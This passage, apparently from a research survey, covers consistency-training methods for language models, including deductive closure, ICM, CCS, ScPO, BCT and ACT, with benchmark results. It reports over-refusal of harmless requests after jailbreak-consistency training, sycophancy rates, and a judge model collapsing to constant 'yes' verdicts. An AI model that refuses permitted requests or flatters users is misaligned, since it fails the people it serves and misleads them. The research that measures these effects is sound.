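In general, the seed survives only if its odds of being true exceed the product of one factor per related statement. An implication with probability *p* contributes max(*p*, 1 − *p*)/*p*, and a contradiction with probability *q* contributes max(*q*, 1 − *q*)/(1 − *q*). Here the factors are 0.7/0.3 and 0.8/0.2, so the seed would need odds above 9.3, or a probability above about 0.90. No factor is below 1, so a statement that fits the seed cannot lower the odds it needs, while one that conflicts with it always raises them. Each additional statement the model writes is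 therefore another chance for a true seed to be rejected.

This makes errors in the second step serious. Akyürek and colleagues checked 100 generated implications and contradictions by hand and found that 74 were valid. After the model double-checked each logical relation, 33 remained, of which 27 were valid.

They tested the method on Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta, using CREAK, a collection of true and false claims about people, places and things. With seed statements generated by the model, accuracy rose from 71.7% to 83.5%. Without the step that enforces consistency, accuracy reached 77.5%, so about half of the gain came from training on the model's own statements and half from enforcing consistency. However, a version trained on 93 seed statements to which the model assigned high probability reached 80.0%, which was not significantly worse than the full method. The benefit of adding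 implications and contradictions is therefore uncertain.

Akyürek and colleagues also prove that a simpler version of the method, without the consistency step, improves the answer to a question under two conditions. The answers to related seed questions must be right with probability at least *p*\*, and seeing a correct seed answer must on average multiply the model's chance of answering the original question correctly by at least 1/*p*\*. If *p*\* is 0.8 and the model answers the original question correctly half the time, seeing a correct seed answer would have to raise that to at least 62.5%. The proof explains how text the model writes itself can help, but it doesn't cover what the consistency step adds.

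A second test used 250 pairs of similar claims, one true and one false, such as "Zendaya was raised in the US" and "Zendaya was raised in Scotland". Akyürek and colleagues report how often the model called both claims true, how often it got both right, and its overall accuracy. Because each pair contains exactly one true claim, these three figures determine the remaining two columns.

| Version | Both called true | Both called false | Both right | Both wrong | Accuracy |
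|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.4% | 18.4% | 36.8% | 10.4% | 63.2% |
| Seeds only | 20.4% | 28.8% | 47.6% | 3.2% | 72.2% |
| Seeds and contradictions | 12.0% | 36.8% | 47.6% | 3.6% | 72.0% |
| Full method | 19.2% | 27.6% | 49.6% | 3.6% | 73.0% |

The paper counts a model as incoherent when it calls both claims in a pair true, and by that measure the version with contradictions did best. But that version got no more pairs right than the one trained on seeds alone, and it called both claims false twice as often as the untrained model. Calling both false is a mistake but not a logical contradiction, because someone could have grown up in a third country, so a model can avoid contradicting itself by rejecting more claims.

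When developers supply the seed, they decide in advance which belief will survive, so the method is useful for updating a model. MQuAKE tests whether a model can draw conclusions from new facts. After ordinary fine-tuning on ten new facts, 0.7% of answers were correct, compared with 41.7% after deductive closure training in which the model first listed related background facts. With 1,000 new facts, ordinary fine-tuning reached 4.1% and deductive closure training 12.3%.

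Many of the model's conclusions were only plausible. Given the invented fact that the basketball player Chauncey Billups is associated with pesäpallo, a sport popular in Finland, it wrote that he was born in Finland. Akyürek and colleagues classified 36% of the statements produced this way as strict implications and 69% as plausible. Training then treats the guesses as facts. The researchers also warn that people could use the method to make a model believe a coherent set of falsehoods.

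### Contradictory preferences

The same kind of repair can apply to comparisons. A model that judges responses in pairs may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and a second model trained on these judgments as pseudo-labels would receive conflicting training signals. *Aligning with Logic* (2025) is about measuring and improving the logical consistency of such preferences. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) cites it as earlier work.

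One possible repair is to choose the most probable ranking, much as deductive closure training chooses labels. Suppose the judge prefers A to B with probability 0.9, B to C with probability 0.8, and C to A with probability 0.6. If the choices are independent, this cycle has a probability of 0.432. Reversing the weakest preference gives the ranking A, B, C, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.288, higher than any other ranking. If all three preferences are equally strong, the result depends on how the procedure breaks ties.

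Another repair method fits one score to each response, as reward models do, and then replaces the original verdicts with the ones the scores imply. This always removes cycles, but it can also change verdicts that did not conflict, as in the earlier example with five raters. Ideally, a repair method would leave those verdicts unchanged.

A model can also contradict itself by expressing a preference in more than one way. If a developer asks which of two responses is better, the model writes a verdict. Its probabilities can give a different answer. Direct preference optimisation, a common alternative to training a separate reward model, treats the following quantity as the model's implicit reward for a response *y* to a prompt *x*:

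$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here *p*<sub>ref</sub> is the model before preference training and β is a positive constant. Suppose training doubles the probability of response A and leaves that of response B unchanged. The implicit reward favours A by β ln 2, yet the same model may choose B when asked to compare them. If the model then labels data for its own training, the labels will depend on whether the developer uses the implicit reward or the model's stated choice.

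Li and colleagues found a closely related conflict in their style task. Alpaca-30B rewrote a sentence to fit a given style, then judged whether the original or the rewrite fit the style better. It chose the original in 24.1% of cases.

Developers could keep only the comparisons on which the signals agree, or train one signal to match the other. The first option discards the disputed cases, which may be the most informative, and the second requires deciding which signal to trust. Agreement between the signals is weaker evidence than agreement between two people, because both signals come from the same parameters and are likely to share errors. Developers would need human ratings or some other outside standard to check whether the repaired preferences are better.

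### Verdicts on one rule and on many

Developers increasingly use models to judge whether a response breaks any of a long list of rules. If breaking one rule means breaking the ruleset, the verdict on the whole should follow from the verdicts on the parts. Liao and colleagues code "yes, this is a violation" as 1, "unsure" as ½ and "no" as 0, and require that

$$Y_C(s)=\max_{c_i\in C}Y_{c_i}(s),$$

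where *Y*<sub>C</sub>(*s*) is the verdict on scenario *s* under the whole ruleset *C*, and *Y*<sub>c_i</sub>(*s*) is the verdict when the judge sees only rule *c*<sub>i</sub>.

Researchers tested six models on 500 scenarios with 57 short rules adapted from OpenAI's model specification. In one scenario, an exhausted parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a ten-year-old, and the assistant gives typical doses and says it would probably try melatonin. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this response broke the rule against giving regulated advice when shown only that rule, but found no violation when shown all 57.

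The judges' verdicts conflicted in roughly 10% to 30% of scenarios with two rules and 40% to 80% of those with 57. In nearly all the significant changes, a judge was more lenient toward a response when given the other rules too. Liao and colleagues also had the judges list a verdict on every rule before giving the overall one. The overall verdict almost always matched that list, so the judges could combine verdicts correctly but judged individual rules differently when the list was longer.

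Majority voting among consistent authors could not produce these lenient contradictions, because "This response breaks rule 1" and "This response breaks no rule" cannot both be true. The surrounding rules are a more likely cause than the discursive dilemma.

Compared with a plain prompt, asking for a verdict on each rule reduced inconsistency in GPT-OSS-120B from 62.8% to 47.2% but increased it in Muse-Glimmer-30B from 44.2% to 50.2%. Liao and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on consistent examples, which had worked for Li and colleagues. Such examples were expensive to collect, and the trained models did poorly on new scenarios.

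They had more success with reinforcement learning, using a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model produces eight judgments of the same scenario, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. The main part of the score is the probability that the overall verdict matches the one implied by the original model's separate verdicts on each rule. If *P*<sub>i</sub> is the original model's estimated distribution of verdicts on rule *i*, the scores are

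$$\text{yes: }1-\prod_i P_i(\text{not yes}),\qquad \text{no: }\prod_i P_i(\text{no}),$$

and "unsure" gets the remainder. A separate penalty discourages the model from changing its verdicts on single rules. The overall verdict therefore gives way by design. Liao and colleagues say that training in the other direction would be equally valid, and that developers should make the choice explicitly.

Inconsistency on new scenarios fell from 70.9% to 37.5% for Google's Gemma-4-31B. Training changed 36.4% of its overall verdicts but only 3.7% of its verdicts on single rules, and the model still used all three possible answers. Its reasoning about the ruleset grew from about 1,600 to 2,200 tokens (small pieces of text a model processes).

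The same method gave a more troubling result with Qwen3-8B, a smaller model from Alibaba. Inconsistency again fell substantially, but training changed 81.6% of the model's overall verdicts, and it now answered "yes" to nearly every full ruleset. Liao and colleagues argue that the model was not exploiting the reward, because its verdicts on individual rules still varied. But its overall verdict had become almost useless for telling acceptable responses from unacceptable ones.

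The scoring rule makes this outcome easy to reach. If a judge wrongly finds a violation of each rule in 2% of acceptable responses, and these errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm across 57 rules is 1 − 0.98<sup>57</sup>, or about 68%. "Yes" would then be the best-scoring verdict for most acceptable responses. A judge could easily make this mistake with rules such as "Be creative" and "Be warm". Li and colleagues guarded against a constant answer by randomising which verdict counted as consistent, but the multi-rule reward has no comparable safeguard.

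Liao and colleagues did not measure accuracy because the specification has no answer key, so their experiments cannot show whether the stricter verdicts were better. In some cases they probably were. One response told a "buzzed" passenger to take the wheel from her drunk husband. GPT-OSS-120B judged that this encouraged illicit behaviour when given only the rule about such behaviour, but called it safe behaviour when given the full list. Other changes in verdict may be reasonable readings of the rules together. "Be concise and conversational" is less demanding when the rule before it calls for thoroughness, and courts likewise read a statute as a whole. For rules that qualify one another, the maximum may be the wrong consistency relation, and in that case training a judge to satisfy it would make the judge too strict.

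An explicit ranking of the rules addresses part of this objection. Liao and colleagues repeated the test with OpenAI's original hierarchy and counted only missed violations of the 20 top-level rules. Every judge was still inconsistent in at least 20% of scenarios.

Another option is to change the rules instead of the model. Liao and colleagues built RuleForge, a system in which one model looks for scenarios where the rules are ambiguous and another rewrites the rules to settle them. They selected two revised rulesets that stated which rules take priority. With Gemma-4-31B unchanged as the judge, the new wording made its verdicts consistent in 17.8% and 21.4% of scenarios where they had conflicted before, and inconsistent in 4.0% where they had agreed. One revision put the user's explicit instructions ahead of the safety and legal rules, and the other reversed that order.

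## Letting a model relabel data by coherence

Internal coherence maximization (ICM) needs much less guidance than training on logical relations, which a developer has to specify. It searches for the labels that a pretrained model can best predict from one another, subject to a simple rule against contradictions, then trains the model on them. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method on the premise that a pretrained model already has concepts such as truth and helpfulness, so training only has to draw them out.

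Relabeling by coherence is attractive for data written by many people because annotators don't supply the new labels, so their lapses don't enter those labels directly. But the model may label the data by a different concept from the one the developer intended, a weakness an older method also had.

### Contrast-consistent search

Collin Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS) in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). For each yes-or-no question, they made two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". They ran both through a model and recorded its activations, the numbers that the network computes internally. A small classifier called a probe turned each text's activations into a probability that the text was true. Training left the language model unchanged and adjusted only the probe, to minimise the average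 of

$$\big[p^+-(1-p^-)\big]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2,$$

where *p*⁺ is the probability for the text ending in "Yes" and *p*⁻ the probability for the one ending in "No". The left-hand term is zero when the two add up to 1, and the other term keeps the probe from settling on 0.5 for both. The method rested on the claim that truth satisfies such constraints and few other features in a model do.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can satisfy both terms by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. Such a probe gives 1 to the "Yes" text and 0 to the "No" text when a question has the feature, and the reverse when it doesn't. Both terms are then zero for every question, although the probe may carry no information about truth. The proof shows that such probes are possible, but not that training will find them.

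Farquhar and colleagues showed experimentally that training often finds them. They added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random to film reviews, and the probes tracked Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's. They acknowledge that the probe may have detected only whether two words matched. In a subtler test, the prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, predicted Alice's answer on new texts about companies. A standard statistical method with no consistency condition made predictions similar to those of CCS, so the condition may have contributed little.

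Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to face the same problem. Representing what political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, and those beliefs can be as consistent as the truth.

### The score and the search

ICM adds a requirement that the labels predict one another. For a set *D* of examples *x*<sub>i</sub> with labels *y*<sub>i</sub>, the score is

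$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\log P_\theta\big(y_i\mid x_i,\,D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big)-\sum_{i,j}c(x_i,y_i,x_j,y_j).$$

The sum on the left is the mutual predictability of the labels. For each example, the model estimates the probability of its label given all the other examples and their labels. The function *c* is 1 if two labels contradict each other and 0 otherwise, and α sets the balance between the two parts.

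Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

- *x*₁: lying is more harmless than honesty
- *x*₂: honesty is more harmless than lying
- *x*₃: hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code
- *x*₄: writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests

The labels of *x*₁ and *x*₂ must differ, and so must those of *x*₃ and *x*₄. The table shows scores for four of the sixteen possible labellings, using invented probabilities and α = 50, Wen and colleagues' starting value. Each contradictory pair counts twice because the sum runs over both orders.

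| Labels of *x*₁ to *x*₄ | Probability of each label given the other three | Mutual predictability | Contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| false, true, false, true | 0.95 | −0.21 | 0 | −10.3 |
| true, false, true, false | 0.85 | −0.65 | 0 | −32.5 |
| false, true, true, false | 0.40 | −3.67 | 0 | −183.3 |
| true, true, true, true | 0.97 | −0.12 | 4 | −10.1 |

The labelling that favours honesty and correct code does far better than the mixed one, which follows no single concept. It also does better than its exact reverse, but only because the model already associates harmlessness with honesty. The CCS loss cannot distinguish a labelling from its reverse, so someone has to decide which direction of the probe means "true".

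Calling everything true scores highest here, because a small gain in predictability outweighs two contradictions when α is large. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score alone did leave many contradictions in the labels, so their search also repairs them directly:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, usually eight, and repairs any contradictions.
2. It picks an example, with or without a label, favouring unlabelled ones that have a logical connection to those already labelled.
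3. It gives this example the label that the model finds most probable given all the others.
4. If two labels now conflict, it tries every consistent combination for that pair and keeps the one with the highest score.
5. It accepts the change if the score rises. If the score falls by Δ, it accepts with probability *e*<sup>−Δ/T</sup>, where the temperature *T* declines as the search goes on.

Suppose the random start wrongly labels *x*₁ true. When the search reaches *x*₂ and the model labels it true too, the repair step compares "true, false" with "false, true" and can correct the mistake. Accepting some changes that lower the score lets the search escape a poor set of labels. The search averaged two to four steps per example.

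### Results against human labels

Wen and colleagues compared models trained on ICM labels with models trained on labels from other sources, using four tasks. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. For GSM8K, the model judged whether solutions to school math problems were correct. For Alpaca, a dataset that shares its name with the model described earlier, it chose the more helpful and harmless of two responses. In the last task, it read two blog posts and guessed which one a man had written. Wen and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B for GSM8K and the 70B model for TruthfulQA and Alpaca.

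| Task | ICM labels | Reference or human labels | Labels from GPT-4o | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% (reference) | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 78.1% (reference) | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | 65.5% (one annotator per item) | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Author's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% (reference) | 77.0% | – |

Alpaca is the most relevant of these tasks because people disagree about it. The training labels came from one annotator per item, while a test answer counted as correct if it matched the majority of four people. ICM's 2.5-point gain therefore means that it matched the majority more often than training on individual people's labels did. This fits the idea that ICM avoids individual errors, but the gain is modest and does not show that the majority was right.

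On the gender task, five annotators reached 60% accuracy on the test items, although their labels were perfectly consistent. Wen and colleagues chose this task because models are much better at it than people. The result is the clearest evidence that ICM can outperform human labels when people lack the relevant skill.

The results looked "too good to be true" to Wen and colleagues, who suspected that the correct labels had leaked into training. So they repeated the search on files without labels, and one of them replicated the findings with different code on the pretrained version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They also started the search on TruthfulQA with entirely wrong labels, which lowered accuracy only moderately. When they removed the rule against contradictions, the search almost always gave every item the same label on Alpaca, but rarely did so on TruthfulQA.

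Another test compared ICM labels with reference labels that the researchers had randomly corrupted to the same error rate. The ICM labels worked better as examples. Wen and colleagues suspect this is because the ICM labels fit the model's own understanding of the task. If so, the remaining errors are systematic, and a developer could not remove them by averaging over more labels, as they could with random errors.

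Wen and colleagues used a version of ICM designed for larger datasets to label 5,000 comparisons with the pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet. They trained a reward model on these labels and then trained an assistant against it. On average, this assistant matched one trained with production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code. A reward model based on Claude 4 Opus scored both assistants, so the scores measure how well each met Anthropic's existing standard.

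ICM did less well when the reward models themselves were compared. For Claude 4 Sonnet, 5,000 human labels beat 5,000 ICM labels on average. ICM did better when human labels were scarce, with 5,000 ICM labels beating 512 human labels by 6%. On two difficult test sets, most reward models scored close to chance, while the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. A strong model can therefore still learn something from good human labels that ICM does not elicit.

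### When the model finds a different concept

Wen and colleagues designed one task to make ICM fail. They imagined a person who likes poems about the sun, and built pairs in which only one poem contained the word "sun". They then asked the model which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance, because the pretrained model's concept of a good poem did not include this preference. ICM can elicit only concepts that the model readily applies, which Wen and colleagues call "salient".

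A concept may also be familiar to the model but less salient than another. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports tests of this on LIAR, a collection of political statements. When the prompt asked for each statement's political leaning, the labels from unsupervised methods matched it. When the prompt asked whether the statements were true, the labels from all but one method still matched political leaning more closely than truth. When the prompt asked which online comments were sexually explicit, the labels from nearly all the methods matched toxicity at least as well as sexual explicitness. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) conclude that no technique did reliably well on the three kinds of challenge they set, in a summary of the same study titled *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*.

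These failures matter for text by many authors because an author's political leaning makes some of their judgments predictable from others. A developer who asked for accurate labels could get consistent but partisan ones, and checking them for contradictions would not reveal the problem. The developer would need some trusted labels for cases where the accurate label differs from the one that political leaning would predict.

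The three authors with the rankings a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b show how ICM could handle disagreement over values. Suppose a model has learned these authors' views exactly, and ICM has to label "a above b", "b above c" and "c above a". The rule against contradictions compares only two labels at a time, so it does not rule out the cycle in which all three statements are accepted. Mutual predictability penalizes that cycle, because no author who accepts two of the statements accepts the third. Any two of an author's three answers identify that author and so predict the third, which gives each author's set of labels the highest possible score.

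ICM could therefore avoid the majority's contradiction by labelling the data according to one author's ranking. The random starting labels would help determine which author's. The score would not favour the author who had written the most, because it measures only how well the labels predict one another. This case is idealised, but it shows how a method can remove a contradiction by eliminating the disagreement between authors that caused it.

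In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei use ICM to test whether pretrained models have a capacity for moral reasoning that can be elicited without human labels. They point out that ground truth is hard to construct because there are several moral frameworks. That also makes success hard to interpret, since labels that match a moral benchmark may only show that the model's most salient framework is the one the benchmark's designers used.

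### Preferring the majority answer

Another way to avoid human labels is to train a model toward the answer it gives most often. Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, turn self-consistency decoding into a training method, which they abbreviate to ScPO. The model answers each problem several times, usually eight. If the most common final answer has enough votes, training pairs a response that reached it, *y*⁺, with one that reached the least common answer, *y*⁻. The loss for the pair is

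$$-w\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y^+)-\hat r(x,y^-)\big)-\frac{\eta w}{|y^+|}\log p_\theta(y^+\mid x).$$

Here σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−z</sup>), and *r̂* is the implicit reward from direct preference optimisation, with the model at the start of the round as the reference. The constant η sets how strongly training also raises the probability of the winning response, and |*y*⁺| is the length of that response. The weight *w* is the difference between the two answers' vote counts, divided by the number of sampled responses. If five of eight responses give 18, two give 20 and one gives 24, the model learns to prefer 18 to 24 with a weight of (5 − 1)/8 = 0.5.

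Prasad and colleagues tested the method on versions of Llama-3 8B. MATH contains competition problems for high-school students, and ZebraLogic contains logic-grid puzzles. The figures are for single answers, without voting.

| Test | Before training | After two rounds of ScPO | After two rounds with correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 41.2% | 63.9% | 64.3% |
| MATH | 14.5% | 19.7% | 20.3% |
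| ZebraLogic | 11.6% | 18.1% | – |

On the mathematics tests, ScPO came within one percentage point of training with an answer key. On ZebraLogic, the small model slightly overtook Llama-3 70B, which scored 17.2%. However, the small model had trained on the test puzzles, though without their solutions. Most of the gain came from easy puzzles, where accuracy rose from 40.0% to 58.2%. On hard ones, it rose only from 0.4% to 2.5%.

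The method works when a model's wrong answers vary. If a model gets a problem right 30% of the time and no wrong answer appears in more than 10% of responses, a large enough vote will almost always pick the right answer. On these tests, vote share and accuracy had a correlation of about 0.8. But if the model often makes the same mistake, training will reinforce it. Requiring a larger share of the vote helps, but leaves fewer examples. After one round, accuracy on MATH was 15.4% when the winning answer needed 10% of the votes, 17.4% at 50%, and 14.8% at 70%, which left about 700 pairs.

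A majority vote is less useful on value questions. Moral advice usually has no final answer to count, and Prasad and colleagues leave such tasks to future work. A yes-or-no question has a final answer, but mistakes cannot spread across several wrong answers, so the vote can only confirm the way the model already leans. When that lean comes from a split among authors, the vote measures how common an opinion is, not whether it is correct.

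ScPO could also worsen contradictions between questions, as self-consistency decoding does. If a model reproduces the two-to-one split among the three authors and answers each of their questions eight times, "yes" wins the vote 74% of the time, "no" wins 9%, and the rest are ties. Training would therefore build the three-way cycle into the model itself.

### Coherence as joint likelihood

Qiu and colleagues offer a theory of why unsupervised methods such as ICM can improve accuracy. They define the coherence of a complete set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability, with the model giving the answers one after another:

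$$\chi(a_1,\dots,a_n)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2P(a_i\mid a_1,\dots,a_{i-1})$$

ICM measures mutual predictability by predicting each label from all the others, whereas joint probability predicts each label only from the earlier ones. If one of the three authors had written 80% of the text, joint probability would favour that author's ranking, while mutual predictability would treat all three rankings alike.

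The answer with the highest joint probability doesn't always match the majority either. In one of Qiu and colleagues' examples, the probability that someone uses mayonnaise on both burgers and fries is 0.3, and four combinations without any mayonnaise have a probability of 0.175 each. The most coherent answer is mayonnaise on both. If we read the probabilities as shares of people, the choice of 30% wins even though the other 70% avoid mayonnaise, because those 70% differ in what they use instead.

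The definition assumes that the order of the questions doesn't affect the total. Betz and Richardson found that their pretrained models often broke the equivalent rule for pairs of statements. Qiu and colleagues treat the assumption as an approximation for language models and say that nobody has yet bounded the error. Their sampling procedure doesn't need the rule to hold exactly, but coherence equals joint probability only if it does.

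The theory's main use for coherence is as a regularizer, a penalty that keeps a model from fitting a few labels in an arbitrary way. When labels are few, many complete sets of answers agree with them. The number of bits needed to describe a set under the pretrained model is −χ, so the penalty favours the sets that the model can describe most briefly. Qiu and colleagues consider the answers that maximise accuracy on *N* labelled examples minus a penalty that grows with this length. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

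$$\text{accuracy}\ \ge\ 1-\sqrt{\frac{2G+2\log_2(1/\delta)}{N}},\qquad G=-2\chi(a^*)+\log_2e,$$

where *a*\* is the full set of correct answers. The guarantee is stronger when the pretrained model finds the correct answers more coherent.

The bound is loose even in a favourable case, and bias in the model weakens it considerably. Suppose there are 1,000 questions and the model gives each correct answer a probability of 0.99 after seeing the earlier correct ones. Guaranteeing 80% accuracy with 95% confidence would then take about 1,740 labelled examples, which is more than there are questions. If a bias halves the probability of the correct answer on 100 of the questions, the number rises to about 11,740.

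Informally, Qiu and colleagues require the correct answers as a whole to be more coherent than a typical set drawn from the model, though the truth need not be the most likely answer to every question. Without that coherence, the guarantee becomes empty and the method may settle on a coherent set of falsehoods.

They also prove that a lower bound on accuracy in the worst cases is highest when the prior is as close as possible to the distribution that generated the data. They propose a pretrained model as the best available approximation of that distribution. They warn that this does not make coherence the best regularizer in practice, and they have not compared it directly with other regularizers. The proofs also assume some labelled examples, while ICM uses none. To connect the two, they conjecture that the pretraining data can be treated as the labelled examples, and they support this with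 a heuristic argument.

For value questions, there may be no correct set *a*\*. The theory also covers this case by drawing the answers from a distribution, which for many authors would be the range of their views. Accuracy is then the chance of agreeing with a randomly chosen author on a randomly chosen question, and making the answers coherent can lower it. With the three equally common rankings, the majority's contradictory answers agree with a random author 67% of the time, while any one author's consistent answers agree only 56% of the time. A pretrained model that over-represents one group would also bias the result toward that group.

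In response to the worry about coherent falsehoods, Qiu and colleagues argue that new observations tend to expose them. They cite the defence of slavery, which conflicted with the idea of innate human rights. However, they leave open whether coherence and the available evidence are enough to determine a single final set of beliefs.

Their experiments support a link between coherence and truth in one limited setting. GPT-5 wrote honest and deliberately deceptive solutions to difficult mathematics problems, and a very small model scored them. The small model gave the deceptive solutions higher probability when it scored each one separately, but the honest solutions did better on a measure of how much related solutions helped to predict one another. The deception was artificial, since the researchers had asked for it, and subtler errors might not stand out in this way.

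In a further experiment, increasing coherence removed variety that was worth keeping. Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly rewrote its answers to 12 scientific and 4 emotional questions while it could see its other current answers. After 2,048 rounds, the scientific answers had taken on the style of the emotional ones, despite outnumbering them three to one. One answer about photosynthesis included the phrase "infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". Qiu and colleagues chose this setup because it showed the effect most clearly. Two other setups showed the same tendency less consistently.

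## Keeping answers stable across wording, framing and language

The simplest consistency relation is that a model should give the same answer after any change to the question that should make no difference, such as adding the user's opinion, rewording the question or translating it. Pres and colleagues write this as *f*(*g*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*), where *f* is the model, *x* is the question and *g* is the change. A developer who trains for this relation has to decide which changes should make no difference, and which answer the model should keep when its answers differ.

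### Training on the model's plain answer

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues proposed, keeps the answer that a model gives when nothing in the prompt pushes it toward another one. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested it on several Google models. In a post about the study, Irpan, Turner and colleagues illustrate the procedure with simple arithmetic:

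1. The model answers a plain prompt, "What is 2+2?", with "4".
2. The developer adds an irrelevant cue to the prompt: "A math expert usually answers 5."
3. Training makes "4" more probable as the response to the prompt with the cue.

If *x* is the plain prompt, *x*′ the prompt with the cue, and *y* the original model's answer to *x*, the loss is −log *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*′). This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, except that the model wrote the demonstration itself. The same procedure works for jailbreaks, where the plain prompt is a harmful request that the model refuses, and training teaches it to refuse the disguised version too.

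BCT always uses the model's answer to the plain question as the training target, whether or not that answer is right. If the model wrongly answers "5", BCT trains it to keep saying "5" when a user suggests "4".

### Matching internal states

Irpan and colleagues also introduced activation consistency training (ACT), which compares the model's internal activations and ignores its words. A language model reads text from left to right, so a cue affects the activations at every later word. ACT trains the model to process the words after the cue as if the cue were absent. The loss is the average of

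$$\big\lVert h_{\theta,t,l}(x')-h_{\theta_0,t,l}(x)\big\rVert^2$$

over all layers *l* and all positions *t* in the text that both prompts share at the end. Here *h* is the activation at that layer and position, θ stands for the parameters in training, and θ<sub>0</sub> for the original ones. Training on every position made the model behave erratically, so Irpan and colleagues used only the shared ending. A cue at the very end of a prompt therefore leaves ACT almost nothing to match.

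Before any training, an experiment tested whether matching activations would help. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, answered questions where the user suggested a wrong answer, while its activations were overwritten with those from the same prompt without the suggestion. The model avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, up from 49% without overwriting. Overwriting a single layer raised the rate only to 65%.

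### Sycophancy

Irpan and colleagues compared BCT and ACT with two other methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raised the probability of the plain answer relative to the answer the model gave after the cue. The other method fine-tuned the model on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model. In each cell below, the first figure is how often the model avoided a wrong answer that the user suggested. The second is its accuracy without suggestions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

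| Model | Untrained | BCT | ACT | DPO | Older answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 61.7 / 61.6 | 64.0 / 58.6 | 72.0 / 60.9 | 61.8 / 52.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 80.0 / 78.7 | 82.4 / 77.7 | 71.9 / 77.2 | 70.3 / 77.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 74.0 / 66.0 | 73.3 / 66.5 | 66.1 / 65.3 | 64.0 / 65.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 79.5 / 82.3 | 80.1 / 83.3 | 72.5 / 82.9 | 73.0 / 79.7 |
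| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 89.2 / 89.1 | 86.7 / 87.8 | 73.0 / 89.6 | 81.4 / 66.4 |

A perfectly stable model would score below 100% on the first measure, because it would sometimes choose the suggested answer by mistake. If a model with 61% accuracy spread its errors evenly over the three wrong options in each MMLU question, it would pick the suggested answer 13% of the time without any sycophancy. This is close to the 14% that remained when the researchers overwrote the activations. By the same calculation, BCT removed between a third and slightly less than half of the suggestion's effect in each of the five models.

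ACT did about as well as BCT on the Gemma models but hardly helped Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its gain of 0.7 percentage points was within the margin of error, and accuracy fell by 2.5 points. DPO made Gemini considerably more sycophantic, although it was the best method for the smallest model.

### Harmful requests and needless refusals

For the experiments on harmful requests, the researchers kept only training examples in which the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one. They tested the trained models on two sets of jailbreaks, ClearHarm and WildguardTest, and on two sets of harmless requests that look harmful, XSTest and WildJailbreak. The older answers now came from the previous generation of the same model family. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

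| Method | Complied, ClearHarm | Complied, WildguardTest | Answered harmless requests, XSTest | Answered harmless requests, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| Older answers | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

BCT nearly eliminated compliance on ClearHarm, but the model then refused 27% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, up from 2%. Refusals of harmless requests rose less for Gemma 3 27B. BCT cut its compliance on ClearHarm from 76.4% to 11.0%, while the share of harmless requests it answered stayed at 93.0% on XSTest and fell from 97.1% to 89.4% on WildJailbreak. The two harmless sets contain only 86 and 105 requests, so the exact rates on them are uncertain.

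The training examples probably explain much of this over-refusal. Every target was a refusal, so a model could achieve a low loss by refusing everything. Irpan and colleagues point out that developers normally add examples of harmless requests that the model should answer, but the study left these out to compare the methods in isolation.

The two methods have the same goal but change a model differently. In Gemma 3 4B, BCT pushed the activations for the two prompts further apart, while ACT barely raised the probability of the plain answer. Using both on Gemini gave about the same results as BCT alone.

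### Outdated answers

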